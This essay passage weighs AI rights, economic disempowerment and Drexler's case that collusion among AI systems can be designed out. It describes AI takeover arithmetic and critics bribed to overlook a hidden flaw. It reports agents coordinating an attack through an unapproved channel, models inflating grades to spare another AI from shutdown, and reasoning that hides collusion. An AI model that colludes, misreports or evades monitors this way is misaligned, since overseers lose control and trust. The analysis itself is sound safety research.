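If each round of trade is worth at least 0.06% less to the AI than the one before, trade never becomes more valuable than attack. This discount should include the chance that trade will end, for instance because humans switch off the AI. With one round a day, the limit is about 20% a year, which many AIs could probably accept. With one round a month, it is only about 0.7% a year. An AI that expected its makers to replace it within a year or two might well prefer to attack.

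Even when trade is worth more than attacking, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would show them that humans mean to cooperate.

The model treats all AIs as a single player, and Salib and Goldstein suggest that this may be realistic if the first general AI runs as many copies with the same goals. Their argument therefore doesn't need a balance of power and could apply to a single AI. But the model also leaves out the possibility of trade between AIs. If AIs could seize human resources and keep trading among themselves, they would lose much less from war than they do in the model.

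Trade with humans must also stay worthwhile once AIs are better at everything. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because she would lose $500 in fees by doing the work herself. AIs might likewise hire humans to maintain servers so that they could use their computing power for something more valuable.

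This works only if humans don't use up whatever the AIs are short of. AIs that were short of chips could gain by employing humans, who don't need AI chips to live. But if the AIs were short of energy, which humans do need, they would do better to take it all. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AIs would then let humans "starve in the dark".

Salib and Goldstein also accept that rights make no difference to an AI so strong that it could defeat humans while losing almost nothing. In their own account of bargaining, the terms would get worse for humans as AIs approached that strength. Suppose war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. Now suppose the AIs would win 99% of the time and war would destroy only 1%. They can expect about 98%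 from fighting, so humans could get at most about 2% in a peaceful settlement. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would make AIs' rights conditional on duties, such as not improving their own abilities without human oversight. Someone would still have to enforce those duties as the AIs got stronger.

### Losing out within the law

Humans could also lose most of their influence without any AI breaking the law. Hanson concedes much of this in the Quillette essay. As AIs become more capable, wealth will shift towards AIs and towards people who own AIs or the things they need, such as hardware, energy and land. Almost everyone today is in neither group. If the change came suddenly, most people could no longer earn a living and might starve without charity. Hanson proposes insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets if AI suddenly took most jobs.

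AIs might also save more than humans, invest better and protect their wealth better from theft. As a made-up example, suppose humans start with 90% of all wealth and their assets grow by 5% a year, while the AIs' assets grow by 10%. After a century, humans are about 130 times richer but own only 8% of the total. Hanson accepts that humans could live comfortably and "no longer be at the center of running our civilization". He compares this to how some humans already come to run things under the current rules. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, a 2023 post on his blog, he asks people who fear AIs how sure they are that human descendants would treat earlier generations any better.

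In 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a worse outcome in a post on multipolar failure. In his scenario, companies hand their management over to AI one after another, because companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and no human understands the whole system well enough to stop it. Their growth eventually uses up things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and oxygen. This requires no conspiracy, and a balance of power wouldn't prevent it, because competition drives it.

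In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a broader version of the argument, that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to run. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AIs supply the revenue and do the fighting, the government has much less reason to listen to its citizens. These losses also reinforce each other, since people with less money have less influence over the laws that protect what they have left.

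A reader of *AI rights for human safety*, a LessWrong post about Salib and Goldstein's article, asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. One of its authors replied that work that humans still do slowly can take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Farming and manufacturing, for example, shrank as shares of the economy in the twentieth century because they became much more productive. This could support human wages for a long time, but only in jobs that AIs can't do or that customers want humans to do.

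Another worry is that humans couldn't supervise the AIs managing their money. Economists use the term "agency rent" for what a manager can take for itself because the owner can't see what it is doing. Hanson says that research so far doesn't support the idea that these rents grow as the agent becomes more intelligent than the owner. But that research is about human managers, and the gap in intelligence between a shareholder and a chief executive is tiny compared with the gap between a human and a superintelligence.

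Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from doing business with them. They use this to argue that AIs could manage without the vote, but the same reasoning might apply equally to humans in a world governed by AIs. But foreign companies can take their next investment elsewhere, while humans living on old savings would have no new business to withhold and probably nowhere else to go.

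## Drexler's case that collusion can be designed out

Eric Drexler doubts that people need to build superintelligent agents, so he doesn't rely on law or rivalry to restrain them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argues that Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) could do everything a single general AI could, including developing new services.

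Drexler gives the example of a translation system, which would do better if it knew more chemistry, history and psychology, and might come to know far more than any human translator. But its task ends with the text in front of it, so acquiring more computers or protecting itself from shutdown would waste effort. Even a narrow goal can be dangerous if nothing limits it. Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that an AI trying to play the best possible chess might turn everything it could reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler proposes limiting the time and resources for each task, and training systems in ways that discourage planning beyond it.

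Hanson's AIs hold back because they have property to lose, while Drexler's do the jobs that people give them. His 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* divides a large project into four jobs:

- Competing AI systems propose plans and criticise them.
- People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems.
- Specialised AI systems carry out the plan in small steps, on a budget and a schedule.
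- Other AI systems monitor the work and report to people, who can change the plan.

Human organisations already work much like this. Drexler notes in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that no single person understands everything about a Moon mission, yet the spacecraft reaches the Moon.

### The twelve conditions

Drexler accepts that some of these AI systems might be untrustworthy, so he asks what would stop them from conspiring. In 2019 he listed five conditions that help collusion and five that hinder it. He added the pair on communication in 2022.

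| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Few AI systems | Many AI systems |
| Defectors | The plot works even if some refuse to join | One refusal ruins the plot |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that others mostly can't observe |
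| Shared knowledge | All the systems know that these conditions hold | The systems lack knowledge they would need to plot |

Drexler argues that engineers have ordinary reasons to choose most of the right-hand column. Several different proposers give better answers than one, and critics catch mistakes. Fixed models give stable results, and a system usually needs only the information relevant to its task.

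### A plan and its critics

Suppose a city wants a flood barrier. Three AI systems from different developers each design one, and one design contains a hidden flaw that would let its designer take control of the barrier. Ten AI critics then examine each design. They can't contact the designers or each other, they don't know who made which design, and they remember nothing of earlier projects. City officials read the reports and pick a design. Other AI systems build it in stages, while auditors compare each stage with the plan.

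Suppose each of ten critics has a 70% chance of letting the flaw through, either because it misses the flaw or because it keeps quiet to try to earn a reward from the designer. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten let it through is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they are copies of one model and see the same information, they may all give the same answer. The chance is then still 70%, so adding critics does little unless they differ.

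The critics will also raise false alarms. If each one objects to a sound design 10% of the time, it has a 65% chance of drawing at least one objection. Officials who couldn't tell good objections from bad ones would have to reject most sound designs or start ignoring the critics. So the critics need to give reasons that people can check. That is realistic for software, where Drexler expects AI to write code together with proofs that a computer can verify, but much harder for a plan to reform an economy.

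Yudkowsky's designer, which silently promises half the universe to any checker that approves its design, is a more serious threat to this arrangement. Drexler anticipated something similar in 2019, when he wrote that a system clever enough to infer that others like it exist would also infer that very different ones exist, including rivals and hostile judges, and would see that conspiring with them was risky. This is a good answer if the designer needs every critic's silence and can't tell what they want, but it is weaker if nearly every superintelligent critic would recognise the promise as genuine and value a share of the universe. A critic that cares only about its current report has no use for such a share. Drexler's defence against silent deals therefore depends partly on keeping the systems' goals limited, although he wants the arrangement to work even when some of them are untrustworthy.

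### Copies and crowds

One commenter on Drexler's 2022 post expected copies of the same model to collude, because each could reason that the others would choose as it did. The commenter knew of no way to build an AI that treated its copies as strangers. Drexler agreed that copies collude in the trivial sense of giving identical answers to identical questions. He also agreed that they might support each other's deceptions when the questions differ.

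Drexler would therefore sometimes count several copies as a single source of information, and he would use different models for opposing roles such as designer and tester. People who do use copies could keep them from sharing new knowledge, and could even deny them a common clock so that they couldn't time their actions together. Operators could also rerun a copy many times from a saved state and vary the situation to see whether its answers changed. He added that people who hope to align a single AI are planning to trust one copy completely, which seems riskier than anything he had suggested.

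Another commenter doubted that larger groups are harder to organise. Dictators often purge their inner circle to keep it small, because a rebel in a large circle can find more allies. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans. They can both be right, because a coup succeeds once enough people join, so a larger circle gives the plotters more chances to recruit. But a plot against ten critics fails if any one of them exposes it, so each additional critic makes the plot riskier. A large ensemble should resist collusion better than a pair, but only if one honest member is enough to stop the plan.

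### What weak systems could do first

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky granted that people might get fairly weak AI systems not to cooperate with each other, but asked what those systems could do to prevent stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler agreed that this was the key question. He thought such systems could excel at engineering, strategic planning and simulated attacks, and that people could use them to design and build strong defences. The defenders would move first, and could gather huge physical resources and restrict what later attackers could get. Stronger AIs could then plan whatever they liked, "but with limited effect".

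Yudkowsky replied that if the aim was to develop nanotechnology, it would be less dangerous to use one AI that thought about nothing else, though he still expected this to fail. Its developers could install an alarm that went off if it began to think about minds. The alarm would be useless for AI systems that police each other, because they have to think about minds and deception all the time. This is a weakness of Drexler's approach, since an AI needs many of the same skills to criticize other AIs well as to conspire with them. But companies aren't building the kind of AI Yudkowsky preferred either. They train general models on human writing, which is full of material about minds and deception.

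A third participant thought weak, specialised systems could do enough, but expected less careful developers to build a more general system first. This participant guessed that winning the race with specialised systems would take at least a hundred times the resources going into general ones.

Drexler said he was arguing only that some arrangement works, in answer to the claim that every arrangement fails. An example of AIs that would collude therefore doesn't refute him. The commenter who had raised the problem of copies found this standard unhelpful, because researchers have to decide which approaches are most likely to work. Drexler agreed that this matters too.

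A workable arrangement also protects nobody unless people adopt it. Drexler conceded in 2019 that someone would probably build general AI agents unless others prevented it, and that AI services would make them easier to build. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* he adds that even a guaranteed way to make AI behave well wouldn't be enough, because incompetent or malicious people could still build something dangerous. So his case depends on strong defences as well as honest critics, and people must put those defences in place in time, which the defenders in Epoch's Firefox test failed to do.

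### Today's systems and the conditions

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that AI is developing in the direction he described, because developers increasingly combine several models in structured workflows. Most models also stay fixed while people use them, as he recommends. But many AI agents now work on a task for hours or days, keep notes and see the results of their actions. They therefore make a series of decisions informed by what happened earlier, even if the underlying model never changes.

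Many agents also run on a handful of models from a few companies. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which one agent splits up a request and passes the parts to specialised agents, often from different companies. This could add diversity, but the agents' shared protocols also make it easier for them to communicate.

An incident in July 2026 shows the harm that can follow when several of the conditions fail together. During tests at OpenAI, AI agents used an unapproved channel to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that lasted several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the channel and 700 joined the attack, as SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports. Of those 700, 95% ran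 on the same internal research model. The large number of agents gave no protection, because the attack didn't need all of them. It went ahead even though about a tenth of the agents active on the channel when it began stayed out.

OpenAI hadn't set these agents up to check each other, so the incident doesn't show that Drexler's arrangement fails. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, reports that new training will teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. That may help, but it relies on the models behaving well. Drexler would also want to limit the channels themselves.

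### Experiments on price-fixing

Simulated markets let researchers change Drexler's conditions one at a time. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices for competing sellers over many rounds. Most of the sellers used the freely downloadable model DeepSeek-R1. The sellers could see their own prices, sales and profits but not the formula that determined demand. The researchers told patient sellers to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted ones to focus mainly on the present. They then compared the resulting prices with the competitive level, at which no seller could gain by changing its price alone.

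| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One language model, one simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

These results mostly support Drexler. Sellers that gave no weight to the future didn't collude at all, and differences in goals, information or type of algorithm all weakened collusion. Collusion was also weaker with four or five sellers, although three sellers raised prices more than two did. Differences in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. A company that used a small model to check a large one might therefore get less protection than it expected.

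The comparison between sellers and critics is imperfect. A seller that undercuts its rivals wins customers at once, whereas a critic gains from exposing a plot only if people provide a reward. The sellers were also far less capable than the superintelligences Yudkowsky has in mind, and they had no way to verify one another's promises.

Lee and Park (2026) conclude in *Faithful yet Collusive* that reading what a model writes as it reasons isn't a sufficient safeguard against collusion on its own. They tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model was open about its intention to cooperate, but its stated reasoning didn't match what drove its prices. The model whose reasoning matched best also kept prices above the competitive level.

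### Models that protect other models

An AI auditor could also fail without any plot, by going easy on the system it audits. In one scenario from Potter and colleagues' *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a model graded another AI's work, and a low grade would lead to that AI's shutdown. The model had a record of how well the two had worked together, but no instructions about protecting the other AI. All eight models tested sometimes protected it anyway, for instance by inflating its grade. They protected AIs with a cooperative record more often, at rates of up to 99%, but they also protected some uncooperative ones.

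*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but its size was less consistent. The results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replicators also tested four models with the AI under review replaced by a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. They found no significant difference, so the models don't seem to protect other AIs more than they protect people. Larger models in the Qwen 3.5 family generally protected others less.

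That gives less reason to worry about AI solidarity, but not about AI auditors, because a critic that is too lenient does its job badly whatever its motive. The effect of a good record does support Drexler's advice to have AIs make decisions without knowing the history. A company could keep a critic from knowing whose work it is grading and what will happen if the grade is low.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

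Drexler's conditions address only collusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) also covers conflict, where AIs with different goals fail to cooperate, and miscoordination, where AIs fail to work together even though they share a goal. Keeping AI systems ignorant of each other's work could prevent collusion but cause an accident through miscoordination.

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on twelve tasks, teams of AI agents served business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically and safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Siddarth Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed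 to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Every other patient cost $500, which brought the average to at least $1,445.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, and repeated each set-up about thirty times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about one point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models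 therefore didn't reliably make teams safer or more dangerous.

The agents weren't conspiring. They kept to their own parts of the job, tested the complete program less often than a single agent did, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. These habits statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but much less of it on the news task. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

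The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification together with a safety lead, meaning a coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught to about 32 percentage points above that of an ordinary team.

None of these agents had an adversarial role, so the study doesn't directly test the objections of Drexler's critics. But it shows a drawback of dividing work into limited tasks, which is how Drexler hopes to keep AI systems from pursuing goals of their own. An agent that attends only to its own task may ignore a danger outside it. The remedy also makes one agent especially important, while Drexler wants a structure in which no component is critical. If the safety lead were misaligned, the team would lose its best protection. Several leads built on different models might solve this, but Srinivasan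 and colleagues ran every team on a single model. When they instead told all eight coders on the sepsis task that each was personally responsible for safety, the gap remained.
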